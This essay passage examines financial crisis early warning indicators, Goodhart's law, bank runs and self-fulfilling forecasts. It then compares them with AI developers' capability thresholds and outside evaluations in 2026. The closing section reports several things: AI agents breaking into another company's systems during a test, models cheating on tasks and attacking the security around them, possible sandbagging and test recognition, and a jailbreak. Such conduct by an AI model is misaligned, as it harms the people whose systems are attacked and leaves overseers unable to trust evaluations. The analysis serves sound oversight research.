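In the simplest case, the score uses one measure with weight β. If a firm inflates its reported figure by an amount a, its score rises by βa points and it bears a cost of (c/2)a², where c determines how expensive manipulation is. The firm's best choice is a = β/c, which raises its score by β²/c. If β is 2 and c is 4, every firm inflates its figure by 0.5 and gains 1 point. A forecaster who knows this can subtract 1 point from every score to recover the true scores. Firms still bear the cost of manipulation, because a firm that reported honestly would also lose the point and look worse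 than it is.

The correction fails if the cost of manipulation, c, varies in ways the forecaster can't observe. If c is 4 for some firms and 1 for others, the second group gains 4 points, and no single deduction is right for both. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik (2022) in which such differences prevent the forecaster from eliminating the error. Bank regulators are likely to face this problem, since a large international bank can probably rearrange its assets more cheaply than a small lender.

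In this model, doubling an indicator's weight quadruples the distortion. A more informative indicator should usually get a larger weight, so it also attracts more manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart found that averaging several models reduces the effort firms waste on manipulation, especially if the models are very different. Suppose one model gives a weight of 2 to the first of two measures and nothing to the second, and another does the reverse. If c is the same for both measures, each firm would waste 2/c on manipulation under either model alone. Averaging the models gives each measure a weight of 1 and reduces the waste to 1/c.

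### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to use the credit-to-GDP gap to help set capital requirements. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a downturn. The Committee's guide sets the buffer at zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and at 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. Between those limits,

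buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore means a buffer of 1.25 percent. Revisions to the gap as large as those Edge and Meisenzahl found might later change the guide's figure to the full buffer or to zero.

National regulators treat the formula as a guide and may depart from it. Britain's buffer rose to 2 percent in July 2023 even though the gap was negative. The formula can be unreliable, partly because the estimated trend stays high for years after a boom collapses, so the gap can remain negative while credit is growing quickly again. The Federal Reserve kept its buffer at zero throughout the 2010s.

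Regulators have used the gap so loosely that they have put little of the pressure Goodhart had in mind on it. Banks would also find the gap hard to manipulate, since no single bank's lending changes the national total by much. If banks passed their lending to firms outside the rules, the gap would still include it as long as the credit statistics covered those firms. The buffer is easier to avoid because it is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which a bank can reduce in the ways described above.

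It is too early to measure whether the buffer has made the gap a worse predictor. Rich countries have so few banking crises that ten years without one would prove little. If the buffer works well, the gap should appear to predict crises less accurately, because some booms that would once have ended in a crisis will end without one.

### How much does the problem matter in practice?

Indicators often do worse on new data even when nobody has responded to them. The signals approach did much worse on data from 1995 and 1996, before its inventors had published it. Borio and Drehmann's credit indicator also did much worse in 2004–08, before the countercyclical capital buffer existed. To show that responses had weakened an indicator, a researcher would need to find a larger decline than is normal on new data, preferably one that began when the policy changed.

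Economists have often invoked the Lucas critique without measuring its effects. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1996 that econometricians routinely acknowledged it, then claimed either that it didn't apply to their work or that they had dealt with it. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had attacked, tried to test how much people's behaviour shifted when policy changed. They generally concluded that such shifts did not cause the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

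Foreign currency reserves provide a better test. They were among the best-known indicators of currency crises, and emerging markets built them up in the 2000s. Bussière takes this as suggestive evidence that policymakers had learned from the models. His own work with Mulder played a part, because the IMF drew on it when advising countries on how large their reserves should be. Their model, published in 1999, was

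crisis index = −20.78 − 0.38 RER + 0.28 DEBT + 1.67 CA

The index combines the currency's fall with the loss of reserves. RER is the percentage fall in the real exchange rate over the previous four years, DEBT is short-term debt to foreign banks as a percentage of reserves, and CA is the current account deficit as a percentage of GDP. According to the model, a country that doubled its reserves, cutting DEBT from 100 to 50 percent, would lower its index by 14 points.

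Bussière applied this equation, with its original coefficients, to 19 emerging markets between September and December 2008. It explained 34 percent of the variation between them, compared with 48 percent for the crises of the 1990s on which he and Mulder had estimated it. A drop of that size is normal when a model is applied to new data, so the test gives little sign that reserves stopped working as an indicator once countries began to target them. Frankel and Saravelos also found that reserves were still a useful indicator in 2008–09.

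The result depends heavily on Venezuela, though, which had by far the lowest index of the 19 countries and the second-lowest forecast. Without Venezuela, the model explains only about 16 percent of the variation, according to a calculation from Bussière's figures. Bussière was also testing his own model, and he chose the simplest of several versions that he and Mulder had published.

Reserves may have survived as an indicator because they protect a country directly. A central bank can spend them to support its currency, so a government that raises them to satisfy the IMF also becomes safer. But a bank that improves its capital ratio by buying assets with low risk weights has no more capital to absorb losses than before. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi discuss the same distinction for machine learning in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They describe attempts to separate cases where pursuing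 a substitute measure serves the real goal from cases where it does harm, and treat cause and effect as a central question.

Bussière and Mulder's measure of reserves was also harder to manipulate. Suppose a country has $40 billion of reserves and owes foreign banks $40 billion in short-term debt. If it borrows another $20 billion from those banks for a few months, its reserves rise by half, but the ratio of short-term debt to reserves (DEBT) is still 100 percent. The ratio of reserves to imports would show a large improvement.

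Even so, some countries with sizeable reserves came under pressure in late 2008, and a few needed dollars from the Federal Reserve. Bussière sees this as indirect evidence for the impossibility theorem, since the crises that remain after successful prevention should be ones the model can't explain. His model underestimated the pressure in 17 of the 19 countries, by enough to suggest that a factor outside the model had affected nearly all of them. He thinks the crisis probably spread from other countries, which the model didn't account for. That spread would have produced the same errors even if no government had responded to the model.

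## Can a published warning cause or prevent the crisis it predicts?

A published forecast can change the risk it describes. Investors can respond to one within hours, while banks and governments may take months or years to respond to an indicator. If the IMF announced that a country had a 40 percent chance of a currency crisis, investors might sell the currency and bring the crisis on, or the government might borrow reserves and prevent it.

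### Self-fulfilling prophecies and reflexivity

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Merton imagined a bank that was sound until a rumour of insolvency spread in 1932. Depositors who believed the rumour withdrew their money, which ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. He pointed out that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a forecast in a way that makes it wrong.

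Merton added that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition, requiring that at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflected the facts. The same mistake can mislead anyone who assesses an early warning system. If investors sell a currency only because a model rated it as risky, and the currency collapses, the record will show a correct signal even if the model was useless. Successful prevention has the opposite effect, making a good indicator look worse than it is.

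The investor George Soros calls the two-way influence between beliefs and events reflexivity. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he expressed it as a pair of equations:

y = f(x)

x = φ(y)

Here x is the situation and y is what people believe about it. The first equation describes how people try to understand the situation, and the second describes how their decisions change it. Because the situation and people's beliefs depend on each other, both can keep changing without settling down.

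*Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) gives the example of a company that issues shares at an inflated price. The company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 per share. It raises $1,000 from new shares and invests the money at 5 percent, which increases its earnings to $150. If the new shares sell for $10 each, it has to issue 100 of them, and earnings per share fall to $0.75. If enthusiastic investors pay $40, it issues only 25, and earnings per share rise to $1.20. The investors' optimism has increased the earnings per share they use to judge the company, at least for a while.

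Soros distinguishes between negative feedback, which brings beliefs closer to reality, and positive feedback, which drives the two further apart until the process reverses. He says his understanding of reflexivity helped him anticipate the 2008 crisis.

Soros's theory is hard to test because his equations leave the functions f and φ unspecified, so almost any sequence of prices fits them. He acknowledges that reflexive feedback loops "have not been rigorously analyzed", and that an observer can only infer people's beliefs from what they say and do. He originally claimed that reflexivity is always at work, but later limited it to markets far from equilibrium. This concession is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone can identify those markets in advance.

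Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) dispute Soros's view that reflexivity clearly separates economics from physics. They point out that when an investor's forecast fails, he may not know which of his assumptions was wrong. They think Soros's basic idea can be captured more exactly by models of inductive learning, in which people form conjectures from limited information and try to avoid those that are systematically wrong. Theories of bank runs and currency attacks are more exact in another way, because they specify what each person can gain or lose and what he knows about the others.

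### Why a warning can start a run

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard theory of bank runs in 1983. In their theory, a run can ruin a healthy bank because depositors can withdraw at any time while the bank's money is tied up in long-term loans.

Suppose 100 depositors have $1,000 each in a bank. The bank keeps $40,000 in cash and has lent $60,000, which borrowers will repay next year with 10 percent interest. If it sells loans now, it gets only half the amount it lent. The bank can pay up to 45 depositors now and still repay the others in full next year. If everyone wants to withdraw now, it can raise only $70,000, and the last 30 people in the queue get nothing.

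Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do. He should leave his money in the bank and earn interest if he expects few withdrawals, but withdraw too if he expects more than 45. Both outcomes are stable, and the bank's loans don't determine which will occur.

Biggs explains that depositors have good reason to act on a rumour they doubt, because withdrawing by mistake costs far less than staying by mistake. If staying would earn a depositor $20 in interest but could lose him his $1,000 deposit, he should withdraw once he thinks the chance of failure is above about 2 percent. A finance minister might ignore a 5 percent risk of a crisis, but a published warning that a bank had a 5 percent chance of failing could lead depositors to empty it.

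A currency attack works in a similar way. Suppose ten investment funds each hold $3 billion of a country's currency, and the central bank has promised to exchange it for dollars at a fixed rate. With $40 billion of reserves, the bank can pay all ten funds, so no attack can succeed. With $2 billion, one fund can force it to break the promise. With $15 billion, it takes six funds, so each should sell only if it expects at least five others to sell.

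In this middle range, the country can remain vulnerable for years. If a suitable trigger occurs on average one year in ten, there is a 59 percent chance that five years will pass without a crisis. An economist who correctly warned of the danger at the start could therefore look foolish.

A public warning can move all the funds at once because each knows the others have seen it. A fund manager who suspects that reserves are too low may keep the currency because he doubts that others share his suspicion. Once the IMF publishes the same concern, he knows they have read it too. Berg and Pattillo noted a related risk that investors who all focus on the same indicator could cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

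Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that an attack can become more predictable if each speculator has slightly different information. In a simplified version of their model, a speculator pays a cost t to attack and receives 1 if the attack succeeds. It succeeds if more than a share θ of all speculators take part, so a stronger economy has a higher θ. A speculator whose information leaves her undecided doesn't know how many others have seen something worse, and she considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that more than θ of them will attack is then 1 − θ, so attacking is worthwhile if

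1 − θ > t

If the cost of an attack is 0.25, the currency falls whenever θ is below 0.75. If the central bank raises interest rates and the cost increases to 0.5, the currency falls only when θ is below 0.5.

This result holds only if speculators are unsure what the others know. A precise enough public announcement removes that uncertainty, and for a range of economies an attack may then happen or not, as in the example with ten funds. Better public information about a country can therefore make an attack there harder to predict.

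### How often do runs ruin sound banks?

Biggs reviewed studies of US bank runs before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, banks that stopped withdrawals and later reopened had looked no weaker beforehand than banks that had no trouble, which suggests that runs hit sound banks. Some states introduced their own deposit insurance in the early 20th century. One study estimated that in the 1920s this halved the number of banks that had to stop withdrawals because of a run, although runs caused only a small share of all such closures.

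There is much less evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Research on the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had already been weaker than the survivors. Biggs explains that solvent banks could keep the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. If the same is true of countries, a published warning would more often hasten a crisis than create one. But currency investors may have less reliable information than a local bank's large depositors.

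### Can a forecast be accurate if people react to it?

Suppose the risk of a crisis is 60 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and the government takes more precautions the higher the published risk. If p is the published risk, the true risk is

0.6 − 0.5p

If a forecaster publishes a 60 percent risk of a crisis, the government takes precautions that reduce the true risk to 30 percent. If the forecaster publishes 30 percent instead, the government does less and the true risk is 45 percent. Every correction seems to make the forecast wrong again, and some social scientists concluded that accurate public forecasts might be impossible.

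Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that this conclusion was wrong. In the example, the forecaster should publish 40 percent, because the true risk is then 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 40 percent. An accurate forecast always exists if the true risk varies continuously with the published one. The true risk can't be below a published figure of 0 or above one of 100 percent, so as the published figure rises from 0 to 100 percent, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, extends this argument to several forecasts at once.

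*Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) replies to a critic who thought the forecaster in their model found the right figure by correcting one failed forecast after another. That method works for the equation above but can fail for others. If publishing a forecast of p makes the true risk 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 60 percent will alternate between 60 and 40 percent forever, although 50 percent would be accurate. The forecaster has to know beforehand how people will react, which is hard to know when economists have so few crises to study. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

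There may also be no accurate forecast to publish if people's reactions change abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the authorities act only if the published risk is above 30 percent, and their action cuts the true risk from 50 percent to 5 percent. If the forecaster publishes 30 percent or less, the true risk is 50 percent, and if he publishes anything higher, the true risk is 5 percent. Every figure he could publish is therefore wrong, even though he knows exactly how everyone will behave.

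The problem disappears if the response is gradual. Suppose the chance that the authorities act rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 25 percent to certainty at 35 percent. A forecast of about 29.5 percent is then accurate. The forecaster could also publish two risks, 50 percent if the authorities don't act and 5 percent if they do, and let them decide.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a paper on machine learning, concludes more optimistically that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence events. This claim must rely on a looser standard of accuracy, such as being right on average over many forecasts, because no single published figure matches the true risk in the example with the 30 percent threshold.

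When a published forecast can help cause a crisis, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose investors stay calm if the published risk of a crisis is 20 percent or less, and the true risk is then 5 percent. If the published risk is higher, they pull their money out and the true risk is 98 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 98 percent would both be accurate, but publishing the second would make a crisis almost certain.

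A forecaster paid for accuracy might choose a forecast that causes a crisis. If publishing a forecast makes it true, a forecast of 5 percent leads to a 5 percent chance of crisis, and a forecast of 98 percent leads to a 98 percent chance. Forecasts are commonly scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crisis as 1 and no crisis as 0, so lower scores are better. The average score would be 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.0196 for the 98 percent forecast, so the forecaster would do better by publishing the higher one.

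*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, discusses this kind of incentive. One reader commented that a forecaster can gain both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. In the earlier example, where 40 percent was accurate, publishing 42.5 percent would slightly improve the average score, from 0.24 to 0.2388, even though the true risk would be only 38.75 percent. The exaggerated warning would make a crisis a little less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

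### Lucas's defence of economists

After the 2008 crisis, the public wanted to know why economists had not predicted it. *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009) answered that no model would ever forecast sudden falls in asset prices like those that followed the failure of Lehman Brothers. Lucas relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all relevant, generally available information. If a formula could reliably predict a crisis a week ahead, investors would know about it and sell at once, so prices would fall a week earlier.

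This is a strong argument against expecting a reliable public forecast of the date of a crash. The British economist John Kay thought little of Lucas's answer, but he agreed that nobody could have had an objective basis for predicting that Lehman would go into liquidation on 15 September. Creditors who believed such a forecast would have had good reason to withdraw their money before that date.

This argument is much weaker against early warning systems, which estimate the risk of a crisis over one or more years. A writer for Mises Wire, a website that promotes free-market economics, objected that someone can judge a situation unsustainable without knowing when it will end. Investors who learned of such a risk would pay less for shares, but households and banks would still have their debts, so the danger could remain.

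A warning that is useful to a government may also be of little use to a speculator. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 16 percent a year, roughly what Greenwood and colleagues found after booms, and share prices fall by half in a crisis year and rise by 10 percent in other years. Prices would still rise by 0.4 percent a year on average, so a speculator who bet on a fall would lose money. A government still has reason to act, because it also cares about lost jobs and the cost of rescuing banks.

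The record of credit indicators fits this view. The American credit gap was already high when Borio and Lowe published their indicator in 2002, but house prices kept rising until 2006. If investors noticed the warning, it didn't make the crash come sooner. Bluwstein and colleagues also found that credit growth helped predict crises in data going back to 1870.

Neither result strictly tests Lucas's argument, which concerns formulas that investors know to be reliable. For most of the period since 1870 nobody had published such an indicator, and only one major crisis in rich countries followed soon after Borio and Lowe's article. Investors in 2002 also had limited reason to trust measures of credit, which had done poorly in earlier tests.

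Lucas also defended reassuring simulations that Frederic Mishkin, a Federal Reserve governor, had presented in 2007. Lucas said they showed what would happen if no crisis occurred. That is a fair defence of Mishkin, but such a forecast can't warn anyone of a crisis. Lucas thought that emergency policies as large as those used later would have been unwise in 2007, like swerving off the road because an oncoming driver might cross into your lane. This objection is about the harm drastic action can do, so it has less force against milder measures such as higher capital requirements.

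### Do investors act on warnings?

At the IMF forum of November 2001, an audience member asked Peter Garber how many clients acted on Deutsche Bank's forecasts. Garber couldn't say exactly. He said some clients ignored the forecasts because they had their own researchers, and some took the probabilities but not the bank's advice on when to sell. Others might move money, but he thought big trades were "triggered by a very convincing story and not by a machine".

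Garber was describing clients' behaviour from memory and had no data on their trades. But there are good reasons to think he was right about his own model, which used public data that were often out of date, raised many false alarms and often disagreed with other banks' models. He did say that clients might act if every model gave a warning and other evidence agreed. Some clients read the forecasts partly to learn what a big bank was telling its other clients, which is valuable in a run.

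An official warning can have a larger effect. In June 2008 Charles Schumer, a US senator, released a letter to regulators that questioned whether IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, could survive. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised IndyMac, blamed the letter for the run. But IndyMac had already lost heavily on mortgages, so the letter probably hastened a failure that was likely anyway. Most bank failures of the 1930s followed a similar pattern, according to the research that Biggs reviewed.

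### Should warnings be secret?

One good reason for the IMF to keep the results of its two exercises confidential is that investors can act faster than governments. Carmen Reinhart said at the forum that a policymaker needs a signal months ahead, whereas a couple of weeks may be enough for an investor. If both receive a warning on the same day, investors can withdraw their money before the government has done anything to reassure them.

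Because a public warning could start a run, it also needs a higher probability of crisis than a private warning to be worthwhile. Suppose a private false alarm costs 1 unit in needless precautions, and a missed crisis causes 5 units of damage that a warning would have prevented. By the cost rule, the threshold for a private warning is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. If publishing a false alarm also has a 20 percent chance of starting a crisis that costs 10 units, its expected cost rises to 1 + (0.2 × 10), or 3 units. The threshold for a public warning is then 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 percent. At a 25 percent risk, an institution could therefore reasonably warn a government in private without publishing the warning.

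Private warnings work only if officials speak frankly and governments listen. Before 2008 the IMF was just as optimistic in private as in public. A government that receives a private warning can also ignore it without having to explain itself to voters or investors.

Secrecy works only if it covers every country. If the IMF published only its reassuring ratings, investors would treat silence about a country as a warning. Mild wording has a similar problem. Once investors learn that "some concerns" means serious danger, the phrase will alarm them as much as a blunt warning would, while a busy minister may still overlook it.

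Delaying publication gives a government time to prepare, but the crisis may come first. If the risk of a crisis is 16 percent a year, there is about a one in six chance that it would start during a one-year delay.

A published warning is safest if it comes with protection against a run. A depositor whose savings are fully insured gains nothing by withdrawing first, even if the bank fails. In the example of the ten funds, a loan of $20 billion would raise the central bank's reserves from $15 billion to $35 billion, enough to pay all ten. If the IMF announced the loan on the same day it disclosed that the country had been vulnerable, no fund would have reason to sell for fear that the others would.

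## What does this record imply for monitoring dangerous AI?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems test them for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Like the IMF's economists before 2008, they are trying to recognise a danger early enough for someone to act. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares current AI oversight with bank regulation before the crisis and finds two weaknesses in both. Discovering a risk did not mean that anyone acted on it, and regulators who examined banks one at a time could miss a danger building up in all of them. The paper's comparison is with capital rules, so the parallels with the IMF's record are inferences.

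### How companies watch for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The table shows three thresholds that mattered in autumn 2026. The first belongs to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the other two belong to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Threshold | What a model or company must do to cross it | Developer's assessment |
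|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets from a general instruction | Astra met it (1 September) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 5.5 did not meet it (22 September) |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Opus 5.5 did not meet it (22 September), but the company declared it met on the basis of expected progress (10 November) |

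The developers write these definitions, run most of the tests and announce the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automated tests and expert-supervised attacks for the Critical threshold. In one of these, Astra used previously unknown flaws to take control of a computer through its web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model can help with known weapons but has weaknesses that limit how far it could replace scarce human experts.

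Some outsiders also test models before release, including the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Incident reports are another source of warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. But Mehta notes that formal rules largely don't cover systems a company builds only for its own use, which are often its most capable.

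### Do outside evaluators depend on the companies?

Before 2008 the United States could refuse an IMF assessment of its financial system. AI developers have similar power over most of their outside evaluators. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with remote access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

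Readers can take such a short test as stronger evidence than it is. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing had been consistent with this. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card might have thought an outsider had checked the threshold.

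According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Still, its published reviews suggest that it has been franker than the IMF was about the United States. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

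Evaluators also reached different conclusions when they had more access. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It also estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

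Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable and resembles the IMF's fear that a published warning could start a run. But McCandlish acknowledged that the details are also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety.

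An evaluator may also test something other than the product that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak, a way of making the model ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every kind of prohibited cyber request the Institute tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for that test.

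### When tests stop measuring what they should

A test of ability is useless once every new model gets full marks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model had already seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its high score did reflect real ability. Anthropic has a similar problem with tests of how well its models work on their own. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the models had completely outgrown these tests and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

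Neither problem is a true case of Goodhart's law, because both can arise without anyone training the model to pass. Cheating comes closer to one. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. An AI model can distort this measurement by itself, without the kind of manipulation by managers that can make a bank's capital ratio misleading.

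Surveys have not filled the gap. Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. If a task takes six hours of writing code and four hours of waiting for experiments, writing code 12 times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to 4.5, making the whole task only about 2.2 times as fast.

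A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern about Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible. It also noted that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misconduct, so other problems might have gone undetected too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as one limit of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

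OpenAI's test of whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be safer, or it may have recognised the trap. How much the result shows also depends on the number of tests. If there had been 100, a model that attacked 3 percent of the time would still have had about a 5 percent chance of never attacking.

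OpenAI also built this test after the incident, just as economists waited until after the Asian crisis to design models that would have predicted it. Based on retrospective testing, the company believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack. This result is useful, but it is in-sample, and the next incident may take a different form.

### Rules that change as the danger approaches

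Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest thing in AI to the indicators economists used. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it an "early warning threshold". Anthropic fears that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI until people lose control of the process.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the second way of meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that continuing the trend would produce even more acceleration.

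The result depends on small differences in an uncertain number. According to Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August risk report. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. It thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. By October the company's index of test scores showed an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which was too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below 2.

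The baseline is also uncertain. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The credit-to-GDP gap has the same weakness. The wording of the rule matters too. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then on a simple calculation AI alone made progress 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7, times as fast. That would probably count as a "substantial part" of a doubling, but AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

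On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It deserves credit for this, because a company that waits for certainty will act too late. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

Anthropic made the announcement in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American companies can be sued for misleading investors in such documents, which may explain why the clearest warning appeared there. If so, a legal duty to shareholders led to more disclosure than the company's voluntary safety rules did.

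The consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear than they would once have been. Mehta points out that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause or halt development, and the February 2026 version replaced them with published safety goals and risk reports. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". By the August risk report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons.

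Anthropic's reason deserves weight, because if one AI company stops, its rivals may continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Similarly, a bank that stops lending during a boom loses customers to its rivals, and the boom continues. But a company that can rewrite a commitment before keeping it would hurt its business has made a weak commitment. Anthropic has kept some promises early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks about three months before its deadline, but that goal helped it sell its models safely and did not require it to slow down.

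### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to Astra counts against a close parallel with the IMF, where Rajan's 2005 warning changed very little. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back its largest training run until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. These delays were a real disadvantage for a company with several competitors. When it released Astra, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

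The limits on Astra's release are better evidence that capability thresholds work than the training pause is, because OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for a model at this level whether or not an attack had taken place. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the company's concern. Governments and banks also acted quickly in 2008 once banks started to fail.

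OpenAI also decided when it had done enough, without needing any outside body to agree. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, which may have been long enough.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it described in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as a major step up from its predecessor. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together, so the release wasn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows how little a warning changes when each company waits for the others. Zinner reported on 12 November that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the research threshold.

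### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Economists could test their indicators on dozens of past crises. AI has caused no catastrophe on that scale, so nobody can calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for a capability threshold. That is also weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 20 percent a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still be about half.

Economists counted failed attacks on currencies as well as successful ones, and AI researchers could similarly get some data from smaller incidents, such as break-ins and attempts to avoid monitoring. But models of currency crises were poor guides to banking crises, and a test that predicts minor break-ins may likewise be of little use for judging the risk that people lose control of a powerful system.

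Most capability tests also differ from early warning systems because they measure what a model can already do rather than estimate the chance of a future event. When Astra found unknown flaws and used them to take over a computer, OpenAI learned what the model could do, but not the probability that someone would use it to shut down a power grid within 24 months. The test was more like finding that a bank has borrowed 30 times its capital than predicting a run. A high score therefore isn't a false alarm just because no attack follows. Anthropic's research threshold is an exception because a forecast can be enough to meet it.

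AI testers have an easier job in some ways than IMF economists, who had to infer the state of banks from incomplete statistics. A developer can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions. This helps most when the tester wants to show that a model can do something dangerous. If the model fails a test, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since it may not have had the right tools or instructions, or may have deliberately done badly.

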